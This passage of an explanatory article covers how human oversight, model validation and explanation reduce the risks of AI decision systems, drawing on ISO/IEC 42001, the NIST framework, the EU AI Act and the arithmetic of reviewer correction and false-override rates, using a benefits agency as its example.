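# Human oversight, model validation and explanation as ways to reduce the risks of AI systems

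## What is a risk treatment, and what do security controls leave untreated?

Organisations use human oversight, model validation and explanation to reduce the harm AI systems do through wrong, biased or unexplained decisions. Human oversight, sometimes called human supervision, means that people monitor a system and can reject, change or stop what it does. Validation means gathering evidence, before and after release, that a model is fit for its intended use. An explanation is an account of why a system produced a particular output. Standards bodies and lawmakers ask for all three, usually alongside information security, which protects systems and data against intruders, tampering and breakdown. Security does little to prevent wrong answers from a system that is working as its developers built it.

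Suppose a public agency uses a model to decide 10,000 benefit claims a month, and 10% of the decisions are wrong. Some of those 1,000 wrong decisions refuse people who qualify, and others pay people who don't. Real agencies are moving in this direction. *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the UK's Department for Work and Pensions was testing a model that picks out claims for Universal Credit, a state benefit, for review. The department says that its staff will make all the decisions. How much that should reassure claimants depends on what the staff see and how often they go against the model.

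### Risks, treatments and controls

The usual vocabulary comes from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Its *Risk management* (2018), better known as ISO 31000, defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". ISO's notes break this down into a source, an event, the event's consequences and their likelihood. For the agency, the source is a model that has learned imperfect patterns from past claims, and the event is a wrong decision reaching a claimant. The likelihood is one in ten per claim, and the consequences range from an irritating phone call to an eviction.

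What counts as a loss depends on whose objectives are considered. An agency that cares only about its budget might not count a wrongful refusal as a loss, since the refusal saves money. ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023), standard 42001, requires organisations that provide or use AI to assess the consequences for individuals and societies as well as for themselves.

A risk treatment is whatever an organisation decides to do about a risk it has identified. A control is a specific measure that carries out the treatment. So "send out fewer wrong refusals" is a treatment, and a second reader for every refusal is a control. ISO (2018) lists seven options for treatment. Here are six of them, as the agency might apply them:

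- *Avoid the risk.* Stop using the model. Caseworkers then decide all 10,000 claims (and they make mistakes too).
- *Remove the source.* If most of the errors trace back to one unreliable feed of income data, disconnect the feed.
- *Change the likelihood.* Retrain the model, or have someone catch the wrong decisions before the letters go out.
- *Change the consequences.* Keep paying people while they appeal, so that a wrong decision costs them an afternoon of paperwork instead of a month's rent.
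- *Share the risk.* Buy insurance, or sign a contract under which the model's supplier pays for errors. This shrinks the agency's loss, but it does nothing for a claimant unless some of the money reaches them.
- *Retain the risk.* Carry on, having looked at the numbers and decided that they are tolerable.

The remaining option is to take or increase a risk in pursuit of an opportunity, for instance by extending the model to disability claims because it is fast. In a document that matches its AI framework to ISO/IEC 42001, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives a shorter list: mitigating, transferring, avoiding and accepting. Mitigating, or reducing, a risk includes removing its source and changing its likelihood or consequences.

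Residual risk is the risk that remains after the controls are in place. If the agency's controls correct 400 of the 1,000 wrong decisions, 600 remain, and ISO/IEC 42001 requires the organisation to get designated managers' approval to accept them. ISO's older 2009 text adds that residual risk can include unidentified risk. For example, the agency knows about its 10% only if somebody has measured it.

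ISO adds a warning to its definition of a control: "Controls may not always exert the intended or assumed modifying effect." It also warns that a treatment can introduce new risks. For example, a reviewer who is able to change wrong decisions can also change correct ones by mistake. ISO therefore describes treatment as a loop in which the organisation picks an option, carries it out, assesses whether it worked, decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable and repeats the process if it isn't. Assessment is the hard step, because an agency can hire reviewers in a month but needs much longer to find out whether they catch errors.

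### What information security protects

ISO/IEC define information security as preserving the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can read the claim files. Integrity means that nobody has corrupted the files or the model, and availability means that the system runs when staff need it. Even if the agency protects all three well, by encrypting the files, logging every change to the model and keeping spare servers, it still sends out 1,000 letters a month that are authentic, unaltered and on time but contain wrong decisions.

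The average error rate can also hide differences between groups. Suppose 2,000 of the 10,000 claimants are self-employed, and the model gets 600 of their claims wrong, compared with 400 among the other 8,000. The overall error rate is still 10%, but it is 30% for self-employed claimants and 5% for the rest. This gap can arise without an intruder, perhaps because the model had few self-employed people to learn from. NIST's *AI RMF 1.0*, a voluntary framework from 2023, lists "highly secure but unfair systems" as undesirable, along with systems that are accurate but opaque.

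Security controls also leave drift untreated. Drift is a change in the data or the world that makes a model less accurate over time. The agency's model learned from years when most claimants had one employer. As more people earn their income from several, the error rate might rise from 10% to 14% without anyone altering the system, so a security log would show nothing unusual.

In the ISO/IEC vocabulary, "integrity" means accuracy and completeness, so bad data can fairly be called a security failure. That definition doesn't cover a model that draws the wrong conclusion from correct records. Some bodies define cybersecurity more broadly. *Cybersecurity of AI and Standardisation*, from the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, includes the trustworthiness of AI as well as the traditional confidentiality, integrity and availability. This broader definition would cover the model's error, but encryption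 still wouldn't help a claimant who was wrongly refused.

A recent British case shows how much harm can occur without an attack. HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, also pays Child Benefit, and it wanted to find claimants who had moved abroad without reporting it. The Home Office, the interior ministry, matched airline data against HMRC's claimant records. This involved no learned model, but the risk resembles the invented agency's. According to the National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), HMRC opened 23,794 enquiries from August 2025 and suspended payments as soon as it opened each one. The auditors estimate that 38% of the matches HMRC investigated were ineligible claimants. Another 59% were people whom HMRC either confirmed as eligible or removed from the exercise after checking employment records. The National Audit Office's *HMRC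 must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce Child Benefit fraud* reports that more than 8,000 eligible claimants lost their payments without warning.

Some of the false matches came from accurate but incomplete data. People who flew out of Northern Ireland and returned through Ireland across the land border had a recorded departure but no recorded return. HMRC knew that travel data alone could not establish residency. In its 2024 pilot, experienced staff first checked for signs that the claimant was still employed in the UK, which removed 12% of the matches before HMRC contacted anyone. For the rollout, HMRC had only temporary staff and judged the check too complicated for them, so it moved the check to the end of the process, in effect removing a control. The share of ineligible people among the investigated matches fell from 54% in the pilot to 38% in the rollout. The National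 Audit Office warns that the two stages are hard to compare, and HMRC attributes the difference to letting people confirm their eligibility by phone.

HMRC's repairs used much of the ISO list. It stopped opening new enquiries at the end of October 2025, which avoided the risk temporarily. By the time it restarted in March 2026, it had brought back the upfront employment check, which reduces the likelihood of mistakes, and excluded Northern Ireland claimants travelling to Ireland, who were a source of false matches. It also gave people a month to prove their eligibility before it suspended anything, which changes the consequences of a mistake and does not require better matching. A cap of 50 new cases a week limited how many people a new mistake could affect.

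HMRC's handling of the risk fell well short of what ISO calls an "informed decision" to retain it. HMRC had foreseen that some eligible families would lose payments, and had rated the burden on them as small. But the auditors found no proper consideration of how much risk HMRC was willing to accept, and no formal assessment of what dropping the check would do. The exercise did offer a real opportunity, saving an estimated £60 million. The auditors also found that HMRC's performance measures were weighted towards compliance results and gave limited evidence of how claimants had fared.

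Security risks and other AI risks can overlap. Suppose someone with access to the agency's training records relabels a few hundred honest claims from one district as fraudulent. NIST lists this kind of tampering, known as data poisoning, among common security concerns, and access controls are the obvious way to make it less likely. If the tampering succeeds, it leads to wrong refusals, just as an honest mistake in the data would. Testing the model on correctly labelled claims from that district might expose the problem, unless the attacker also altered the test claims. A caseworker who knows the district might notice the odd refusals without learning the cause.

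### What each measure is meant to change

Human oversight covers jobs that differ greatly in what they can prevent. A reviewer is anyone who checks an AI system's outputs, whatever their job title. An override is a reviewer's decision to replace or disregard an output.

A reviewer who approves each decision before it goes out reduces the likelihood of harm. The model still gets 1,000 claims wrong, but fewer of those errors go out in letters. This reviewer has to check about 500 claims every working day. A reviewer who monitors the system watches totals, such as the weekly refusal rate, and can halt the system when they look wrong. This limits how long a fault lasts, but it doesn't catch a single wrong refusal in a week when the totals look normal. A reviewer who samples decisions afterwards might reread 200 of the 10,000 and, with perfect judgement, find about 20 wrong ones. The agency can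 correct those, which reduces the consequences for the people affected. The other 980 or so wrong decisions stand unless the agency uses what it has learned to look for them or to repair the model.

All of these count as human oversight, so a claimant learns very little from being told only that a human is involved. In the Universal Credit trial, the model helps select which claimants' cases staff open, even if staff decide every case.

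Two rates measure the performance of a reviewer who approves outputs. The correction rate is the share of the wrong outputs, here 1,000, that the reviewer detects and corrects. The false override rate is the share of the correct outputs, here 9,000, that the reviewer changes into wrong ones. Because there are nine times as many correct outputs as wrong ones, even a low false override rate can add many errors. Automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output without enough checking or to miss what the system did not flag, lowers the correction rate. Experiments are needed to measure how strong this bias is among real reviewers.

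Validation acts earlier, and is meant to lower the likelihood of errors by keeping an unfit model out of use or showing where it needs repair. It reduces risk only if someone acts on the test results. NIST uses ISO's definition, under which validation confirms with objective evidence that a system meets the requirements for a specific intended use. Verification is narrower and checks whether the system meets its written specification. Suppose the specification says that the model must agree with past caseworkers on 90% of claims, and it does, so it passes verification. If those caseworkers habitually refused self-employed people who qualified, the model will do the same. It then fails validation, because the intended use was to pay the people who are entitled. ISO/IEC 42001 puts "verification and validation" under a single control, which makes it easy for an organisation to do only verification,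 the simpler of the two, and record both as done.

External validation means testing a model on data from a place, period or population that its developers did not use. The agency would want it before buying a model developed only on another country's claims. One round of testing before release isn't enough either, because of drift. Dhiman (2026), in *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*, notes that an annex to ISO/IEC 42001 lists model drift and lack of explainability as AI-specific sources of risk.

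Explanation has the least direct effect on risk, because somebody has to read it, understand it and have the power to act on it. It may lower the likelihood of harm by helping a reviewer spot a wrong output in time, or limit the consequences by helping a refused claimant to appeal.

An explanation also differs from general transparency, which NIST describes as the extent to which information about a system and its outputs is available to the people who interact with it. An agency is being transparent when it lists its model's data sources and error rate on a web page. If it writes to tell a woman that the model counted her two part-time jobs as a single income above the limit, it has given her an explanation, which she can answer with payslips. (NIST instead uses "explainability" for how a system works and "interpretability" for the reasons for a particular output.) The letter helps her only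 if it is true of the model. Faithfulness is the extent to which an explanation reflects what determined the output. If the decision depended on her postcode instead, her payslips would correct something that did not affect it.

One organisation is rarely responsible for all of this. EU law separates the provider, which supplies an AI system, from the deployer, which uses it. If the agency buys its model, the supplier is the provider and the agency is the deployer. The supplier knows how it trained and tested the model, while the agency knows its claimants and employs the reviewers, so each has information the other needs. The EU also has harmonised standards, which are European technical standards with a particular legal effect. Once the EU has cited one in its Official Journal, anyone who follows it is presumed to comply with the law.

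## Which measures do AI standards and laws require?

The EU's AI Act will make human oversight, testing and clear information for users compulsory for many AI systems, but not before December 2027. Until then, organisations mostly adopt these measures under voluntary standards, or because an older law or guidance for their industry calls for them, as SR 26-2 does for model validation at US banks. Both the voluntary and the binding texts describe what an organisation must set up in far more detail than how well those measures must work.

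### Risk treatment in ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard for management systems, meaning the policies, roles and routines an organisation uses to run its AI work. Certification is voluntary. Dhiman notes that a certificate typically lasts three years, with an audit each year, and that the standard governs the organisation's processes. A certified agency may therefore still use a model that gets 10% of its decisions wrong.

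Clause 6.1.3 covers risk treatment. Suppose the benefits agency has finished its risk assessment and is most worried about the refusals among its 1,000 wrong decisions a month. It then has to work through these steps:

1. *Choose the treatments.* The agency decides to make wrong refusals less likely and to soften their consequences.
2. *Work out the controls.* It settles on a second reader for every refusal, a quarterly test of the model on self-employed people's claims, and continued payments during appeals.
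3. *Compare them with Annex A.* This annex lists 38 reference controls. The agency goes through them to make sure it hasn't left out anything necessary, and might notice that its staff have no channel for reporting concerns about the model. It can also adopt controls that aren't in the annex.
4. *Write a statement of applicability.* This document lists the necessary controls and gives reasons for including or excluding controls. An agency that buys its model could exclude a control on developing AI because it develops none.
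5. *Accept what remains.* The agency turns its choices into a treatment plan. Designated managers must approve the plan and accept the residual risk.

An organisation can exclude much in this way, but it has to give written reasons, which an auditor can question. Clause 8.3 then requires the organisation to carry out the plan and verify that it works. The organisation chooses how to verify this and what result is good enough. If the second readers corrected only 50 of the 1,000 errors, the clause would still allow the managers to accept the other 950.

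Summaries of the 38 controls often number them differently. One reason is that Annex B gives guidance on each control under the same number, so A.6.2.4 and B.6.2.4 concern the same thing. NIST's comparison of its own framework with the standard's final draft is a safer guide to which controls bear on the three measures:

- *Validation* shares a control with verification (6.2.4). The controls on deployment (6.2.5), on operation and monitoring (6.2.6) and on event logs (6.2.8) extend the checking into the period of use.
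- *Human oversight* appears in no control's title. The nearest matches are the controls on processes for responsible design and development (6.1.3), technical documentation (6.2.7) and information for users (8.2). For the roles of the people who oversee a system, NIST adds human resources (4.6) and objectives for responsible use (9.3), among others.
- *Explanation* doesn't appear in a title either. NIST points to deployment, data provenance (7.5) and the same two controls on documentation and user information.

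Much of what AI standards and laws require is paperwork. A caseworker can learn from a manual how to override the model, but the agency uses its own risk assessment to decide how many caseworkers to hire and how long each one gets per claim.

### Voluntary guidance

ISO/IEC 23894 adapts the general risk vocabulary of ISO 31000 to AI. It is guidance, so an organisation cannot fail an audit against it. ISO and IEC are also drafting ISO/IEC 42105, *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (DIN, 2025). Public comment on the draft closed on 16 February 2026. ISO/IEC TS 6254, a technical specification, describes objectives and approaches for making models explainable.

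NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary too. It sorts its recommended outcomes into four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Under Map, an organisation defines, assesses and documents its processes for human oversight. Under Measure, it demonstrates that the system is valid and reliable, records the limits on how far the results generalise, and explains the model. Under Manage, it arranges for appeals, overrides and switching off a system that performs badly. It also considers whether an alternative without AI would do the job, a step that organisations can easily skip.

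NIST's framework is more demanding than ISO/IEC 42001 on effectiveness. It calls for organisations to regularly assess the "effectiveness of existing controls", including reports of errors and effects on the communities concerned, and to involve people who didn't build the system in these assessments. An agency that followed it closely would count its second readers as a control and measure their correction rate, but an agency could also ignore the framework without penalty. Dhiman reports that Colorado's original AI law recognised the framework and ISO/IEC 42001 as a basis for a legal defence. Colorado repealed and replaced that law in 2026.

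### Articles 9, 13, 14 and 15 of the AI Act

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on two groups of "high-risk" systems. The first group, listed in Annex III, covers sensitive uses such as hiring, credit scoring, border control and decisions about public benefits. The second, defined through Annex I, covers AI in products that already need an outside safety assessment, such as medical devices. If the invented agency were in an EU country, its model would probably fall under Annex III.

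The provider must run a risk management process for as long as the system exists. Under the European Commission's *Article 9*, which gives the law's current text, the provider first removes or reduces risks through design, as far as technically feasible. It then adds controls for the risks it can't eliminate, and gives deployers information and, where appropriate, training. The residual risk from each hazard and the overall residual risk must both be "judged to be acceptable". The Act doesn't say how much risk is acceptable, and the affected claimants have no vote in the judgement.

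Article 9 is stricter about testing. Before release, the provider must test the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that it defined beforehand and that suit the intended purpose. Setting the thresholds first matters because a provider that has already seen a 10% error rate can easily persuade itself that 10% is acceptable. The duty covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. Better software may not reduce the risk if, for example, the agency gives one reviewer 500 claims a day.

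The European Commission's *Article 13* requires providers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for deployers to understand its outputs and use them appropriately, and to supply clear instructions. In a benefits case, this information goes to the agency and not directly to a refused claimant, although a separate article gives some affected people a right to an explanation. The difference matters in these cases, which the European Commission's *AI Act* gives as an example of decisions where unfairness is hard to assess because it is often impossible to find out why a system reached its result.

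According to the European Commission's *Article 15*, a system must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout its life, and its instructions must declare its accuracy and the metrics used. No single minimum applies to all systems, which is sensible, since an error rate that is tolerable for sorting letters would be unacceptable in surgery. The agency could therefore buy a model with a declared error rate of 10% and have to decide for itself whether that is good enough. A 2026 amendment lets certain systems count as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirement if they satisfy a separate EU law on the security of digital products, but they must still meet the accuracy requirement.

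### What Article 14 asks of oversight

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The provider can build measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the system must enable the people who oversee it to do five things:

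- understand its capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies and malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it in a given case, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation, or bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar.

A provider can demonstrate the power to override or stop a system by showing an inspector a working button. It is harder to demonstrate that a reviewer understands the system and interprets its output correctly, because that depends on the person as well as the screen. The wording on automation bias is weaker still, because it requires only that reviewers can stay aware of the tendency. A reviewer who is aware of it may still approve a wrong refusal.

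Article 26 also requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This would give a regulator some grounds to object to a deployer giving one reviewer 500 claims a day, but the article sets no maximum caseload.

The rules are strictest for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. A deployer can't act on such a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. However, EU or national law can waive the second check as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can do great damage.

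Lawyers could disagree about whether the Act requires evidence that oversight works. Article 14 requires that people can "effectively" oversee the system, and Article 9 requires testing to ensure compliance with all the requirements in the same part of the Act, including Article 14. On that reading, a provider should test its system together with reviewers. For example, it might decide in advance that reviewers must correct at least 60% of the wrong outputs and make no more than 1% of the correct ones wrong. It could then give 20 caseworkers 100 old claims each, including ten that the model got wrong.

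Article 14 can also be read less strictly, since it concerns what the system enables people to do and mentions no correction rate. A provider could choose an easier metric, such as how quickly the stop button works, and argue that it suits the purpose. The stricter reading gives more weight to the word "effectively", but a regulator would have trouble faulting a provider for failing a test that the law doesn't describe. Most Annex III systems are also released without assessment by an outside body. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) notes that outside assessment under that annex currently concerns only biometric systems.

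### When the rules apply

The same regulation, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules. The rules for Annex III systems, originally due on 2 August 2026, now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. EU lawmakers said they delayed the rules mainly because the technical standards and the national enforcement authorities were behind schedule. They did not change the substance of Articles 9, 13 and 14.

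If a provider put a system on the market before the relevant date, the high-risk rules apply only once its design changes significantly. This exemption also covers later copies of the same model. A credit-scoring model that a lender starts using in November 2027 could therefore stay outside the rules for years, and loan applicants might wait indefinitely for the rules to apply. Drift doesn't appear to end the exemption, because it leaves the design unchanged. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, so benefits claimants may have to wait until then.

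The European Union's amendments also let the Commission limit parts of Articles 9 to 15 for products whose own safety laws protect people equally well. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify where these limits apply. Machinery moves to a separate regime. Providers and deployers must still support their staff's "AI literacy", but under the amendments they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. Article 26 still separately requires competent overseers for high-risk systems.

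### Where the harmonised standards stand

What "effectively" and "appropriate" mean in practice will depend largely on the harmonised standards. In May 2023 the Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write them. The bodies missed the original deadline of April 2025 and an extended deadline of August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated on 21 October 2026. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management for organisations that provide AI systems. The rest were still in development, including those on oversight and risk management. The draft risk management standard, prEN 18228, sets an order of preference among controls. In the meantime, Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has written a guide to Article 14, and the European Data Protection Supervisor has a checklist for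 human oversight.

Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained about how CEN and CENELEC make these standards to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. It objected that private bodies were designing rules with far-reaching effects, and that the Commission wasn't doing enough to make the process transparent, inclusive and accountable. In her decision of 25 November 2026, summarised in the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Ombudsman found no maladministration. She accepted that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, and that the finished standards undergo a meaningful review before the Commission approves them. She still encouraged the Commission to press the bodies for more transparency, as the European Ombudsman's *Commission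 asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reported two days later, but her suggestions aren't binding.

prEN 18229-3, on human oversight, is the most important draft for reviewers. According to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), it came out on 7 August 2026 and was open for public comment until 7 October. DIN sells it from €105.20, but the contents list is free.

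The list divides oversight measures into retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention and continuous monitoring. For the benefits agency, these could mean rereading a sample of last month's decisions, stepping in when the software flags an unusual claim, and watching the weekly refusal rate. None of the three headings is specifically for approving every decision before it goes out, which is what many people take human involvement to mean. For remote biometric identification, by contrast, the DIN list has a heading on using technical means to prevent "unreviewed identification outputs", and another on keeping manual reviewers independent.

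Other headings cover problems that Article 14 leaves out. One is about the "reaction timeframe". A reviewer has days to stop a wrong refusal letter but may have less than a second to stop a machine. Another is about cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible. Two more are "Overload and conflict" and, in the part on deployers' measures, "Limitations on residual risk".

The draft also has headings for both awareness of automation bias and testing for it, while Article 14 mentions only awareness. If the final standard required providers to run such a test and set a passing mark, it would do much to settle what "effectively" means. The headings don't show whether the test is compulsory or what would count as failing. Judging by the page numbers, awareness and testing together take up no more than about a page, while the requirements for biometric systems take up more than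 two.

Even a finished standard would be voluntary. A provider could show compliance with the Act in some other way, but it wouldn't have the presumption of compliance that comes with following the standard. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate doesn't bring that presumption, because ISO/IEC 42001 isn't one of the EU's harmonised standards.

### Impact assessments, data, logs and incident reports

The AI Act, like ISO/IEC 42001, includes an impact assessment. Some deployers, including public bodies, must assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use a high-risk system. Both texts also cover data quality. Article 10 of the Act sets criteria for the data that providers use to train and test models. It is hard to find out whether a model treats ethnic groups differently without recording ethnicity, and the 2026 amendments widen the permission to process such sensitive data where this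 is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias.

High-risk systems must also keep logs, and their providers must report serious incidents to the authorities. ISO/IEC 42001 has controls on event logs and on communicating incidents. If the agency logged the model's output, the reviewer's decision and the result of any later check or appeal, it could estimate its reviewers' correction rate and false override rate. These estimates would cover only the claims that somebody looked at again, so the agency would also need to recheck a random sample.

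The table below shows which measures each standard or law requires. "Binding" means legally binding. The first date applies to Annex III systems and the second to regulated products.

| Measure | Source | Binding? | Proof of effectiveness required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human oversight | AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Provider must test for compliance with Article 14, but no minimum correction rate |
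| Human oversight | Draft prEN 18229-3 | No | Has a heading on testing for automation bias |
| Human oversight | Draft ISO/IEC 42105 | No | No, guidance only |
| Validation | AI Act, Articles 9 and 15 | Yes, same dates | Yes, tests of the system against thresholds the provider sets in advance |
| Validation | ISO/IEC 42001, control 6.2.4 | No | Yes, against criteria the organisation sets |
| Explanation | AI Act, Article 13 | Yes, same dates | Provider must test for compliance, but no minimum level of user understanding |
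| Explanation | ISO/IEC TS 6254 | No | No |
| Risk treatment as a whole | ISO/IEC 42001, clauses 6.1.3 and 8.3 | No | Yes, by a method the organisation chooses |
| Risk treatment as a whole | ISO/IEC 23894 | No | No, guidance only |
| All three measures | NIST framework | No | Recommends regular assessment of controls |
| Impact assessment, data quality and logging | AI Act, Articles 10, 12 and 27 | Yes, same dates | No minimum reduction in harm |

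## How much error can a human check remove in principle?

A human check reduces the number of wrong decisions only if the reviewer corrects more errors than they introduce, and even a reviewer who looks careful can introduce more than they correct. The result depends on the model's error rate, the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and the share of its correct decisions that the reviewer wrongly overrides.

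### The error rate after review

Call the model's error rate e, the correction rate h and the false override rate f. Once the reviewer has finished, some of the remaining errors are the model's own, which the reviewer missed. They make up e(1 − h) of all decisions. The others are correct decisions that the reviewer changed into wrong ones, and they make up (1 − e)f. The error rate after review is therefore:

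e(1 − h) + (1 − e)f

Review helps if the share of decisions it corrects, eh, is larger than the share it spoils, (1 − e)f. Rearranging gives the break-even condition:

h/f > (1 − e)/e

The right-hand side is the number of correct decisions the model makes for each wrong one. For the benefits agency, with 9,000 correct decisions and 1,000 wrong ones a month, it is 9. Suppose the agency's reviewers have a correction rate of 40% and a false override rate of 5%, so that h/f is 8. Each month they correct 400 wrong decisions and overturn 450 correct ones, so errors rise from 1,000 to 1,050 even though the reviewers leave 95% of the correct decisions alone.

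A better model makes the reviewers' job harder. If the error rate falls to 2%, there are 49 correct decisions for each wrong one. Out of 10,000 decisions, the same reviewers would correct 80 of the 200 errors but wrongly change 490 of the 9,800 correct decisions, increasing the total from 200 errors to 610.

| Model's error rate | h/f must exceed | Highest tolerable f if h is 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.3 | 17% |
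| 10% | 9 | 4.4% |
| 5% | 19 | 2.1% |
| 2% | 49 | 0.8% |
| 1% | 99 | 0.4% |

The condition can also hold for one group of claimants and fail for another. The agency's model gets 600 of the 2,000 self-employed claims wrong and 400 of the other 8,000. If h and f are the same in both groups, the same reviewers would cut errors to 430 among the self-employed claims but raise them to 620 among the rest. An agency could therefore send only some cases to review, such as the self-employed claims here.

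### Noticing an error and putting it right

Researchers who study AI systems that check AI answers use the same arithmetic. *Correction and Corruption* (2026) separates the rate at which a revision fixes wrong answers from the rate at which it makes right ones wrong. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) splits h into the chance that a check flags a wrong answer and the chance that the flagged answer then becomes right. If a caseworker notices half of the wrong decisions and corrects 80% of those, h is 40%.

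The split matters little when the only choice is to pay or refuse, because overriding a wrong refusal means paying. It matters more for amounts, because a caseworker who suspects that a payment is too low still needs the claimant's payslips to work out the right figure. The chemistry paper describes a similar problem with models. If a detector flags an error without supplying the correct reference value, and the model never learned the fact, hardly any of the flagged answers get corrected.

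The reviewer that catches the most errors doesn't always improve accuracy the most. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026), AI models reviewed a model's answers before it revised them. When the model reviewed its own answers, it detected more errors than any other reviewer tested, but it also rejected 35% of the correct answers, and accuracy did not improve significantly. A reviewer from a different model family detected fewer errors but produced the only significant gain. It made 2.3 rejections for each useful repair, compared with 6.6 for self-review. Self-review did little damage, mainly because the model ignored 83% of the mistaken rejections when revising. Human reviewers may behave differently, but an agency that measured only their correction rate could also overrate those who reject many correct answers.

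### What the formula leaves out

The formula counts every error equally. Suppose all 400 decisions that the reviewers correct are wrongful refusals, all 450 that they spoil become wrongful payments, and a wrongful refusal does five times as much harm as a wrongful payment. The review then prevents 2,000 units of harm and causes 450, so it greatly reduces total harm even though the number of errors rises. If the reviewers mostly turned correct payments into refusals, their mistakes would do far more harm.

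It also treats h and f as given, but they depend on how the reviewer's mistakes overlap with the model's. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* uses a hypothetical example of a tool that gets 90% of diagnoses right and doctors who get 80% right. If the doctors replaced every diagnosis with their own, the error rate would be 20%, twice the tool's. To improve on the tool, they have to override it selectively.

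*Who Should Verify?* (2026) gives a way to calculate how selectively the hospital must adopt the doctors' changes to reduce errors overall. If the doctors' mistakes are independent of the tool's, only the tool is wrong in 8% of cases and only the doctor is wrong in 18%, so the hospital has to adopt helpful changes more than 2.25 times as readily as harmful ones. But the same patients may be hard for both to diagnose. If the tool and the doctor are both wrong in 8% of cases, the doctor can improve only 2% of the diagnoses and can spoil 12%, so the hospital has to adopt helpful changes more than six times as readily.

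Finally, the formula measures only accuracy. It leaves out the reviewers' wages, any delay to payments, and the value of having someone to argue with. In-Mind cites studies in which people expected a human to be easier to persuade than a machine.

### Sensitivity and response bias

h and f tend to rise and fall together, because both depend on how much evidence a reviewer wants before overriding. Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, separates this from the reviewer's skill. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to people who look for inaccurate and unfair AI outputs.

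We can assume that the decision on each claim arouses some amount of suspicion in the caseworker. Wrong decisions arouse more on average, but some look fine and some right ones look odd, so a graph of suspicion would show two overlapping bell curves, one for right decisions and one for wrong. Sensitivity is a reviewer's ability to tell wrong outputs from right ones. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) defines it as the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations, written d′. If d′ is 0, the curves coincide and the reviewer can only guess. Response bias is how much suspicion a reviewer needs before overriding an output.

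*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which is about testing how well people check AI-assisted work, calculates sensitivity from the two rates:

d′ = z(h) − z(f)

Here z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left. For the agency's reviewers, z(40%) is −0.25 and z(5%) is −1.64, so d′ is 1.39. Small tests need an adjustment. A caseworker who catches all ten wrong claims has an h of 100%, which would make d′ infinite, so the paper adds 0.5 to the number caught and 1 to the number of wrong claims, giving 10.5 out of 11.

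Now suppose a manager, worried about the 600 errors that get through, urges the reviewers to override more. They know no more about each claim than they did before, so d′ stays at 1.39 and only their threshold moves. If the curves have the standard bell shape, this is what happens to the 1,000 errors:

| Readiness to override | h | f | Corrected | Spoiled | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
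| Low | 19% | 1.1% | 190 | 105 | 915 |
| Medium | 40% | 5% | 400 | 450 | 1,050 |
| High | 60% | 13% | 600 | 1,150 | 1,550 |

The manager's advice works, in that the reviewers catch 200 more errors. It also makes them spoil 700 more correct decisions.

*Measuring the Human Contribution* also gives a formula for the best threshold. If all mistakes are equally bad, a reviewer should override only when the evidence is at least (1 − e)/e times as likely to come from a wrong output as from a right one. For the agency this is nine times, which produces the "low" row. These reviewers can therefore reduce errors to 915 at best, a reduction of less than a tenth. With a model that is wrong 2% of the time, the best threshold would have them correct about 4 of the 200 errors and spoil about 2 correct decisions, a net reduction of about 2 errors that would hardly justify their salaries.

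If missing an error does five times as much harm as spoiling a correct decision, the threshold drops from 9 to 1.8, and the best policy is close to the "high" row. The manager could then be right, but only if they have considered how much harm each kind of mistake does.

Raising reviewers' sensitivity is more useful than moving their threshold. Reviewers with twice the sensitivity, a d′ of 2.78, could bring the 1,000 errors down to about 405 if misses and false alarms are weighted equally. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, say that effective error detection depends on how detectable the errors are, how capable the overseer is and how well the available interventions work. Urging reviewers to be careful changes none of these, except perhaps by making them concentrate.

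*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) warns that an overall accuracy figure can conceal the threshold at which a reviewer overrides the system. If the system makes 1,000 errors, a reviewer who corrects 100 of them and spoils 50 correct decisions leaves 950 errors. A reviewer who corrects 500 and spoils 450 also leaves 950, but changes the outcome for 950 claimants rather than 150.

### Missing what is rare

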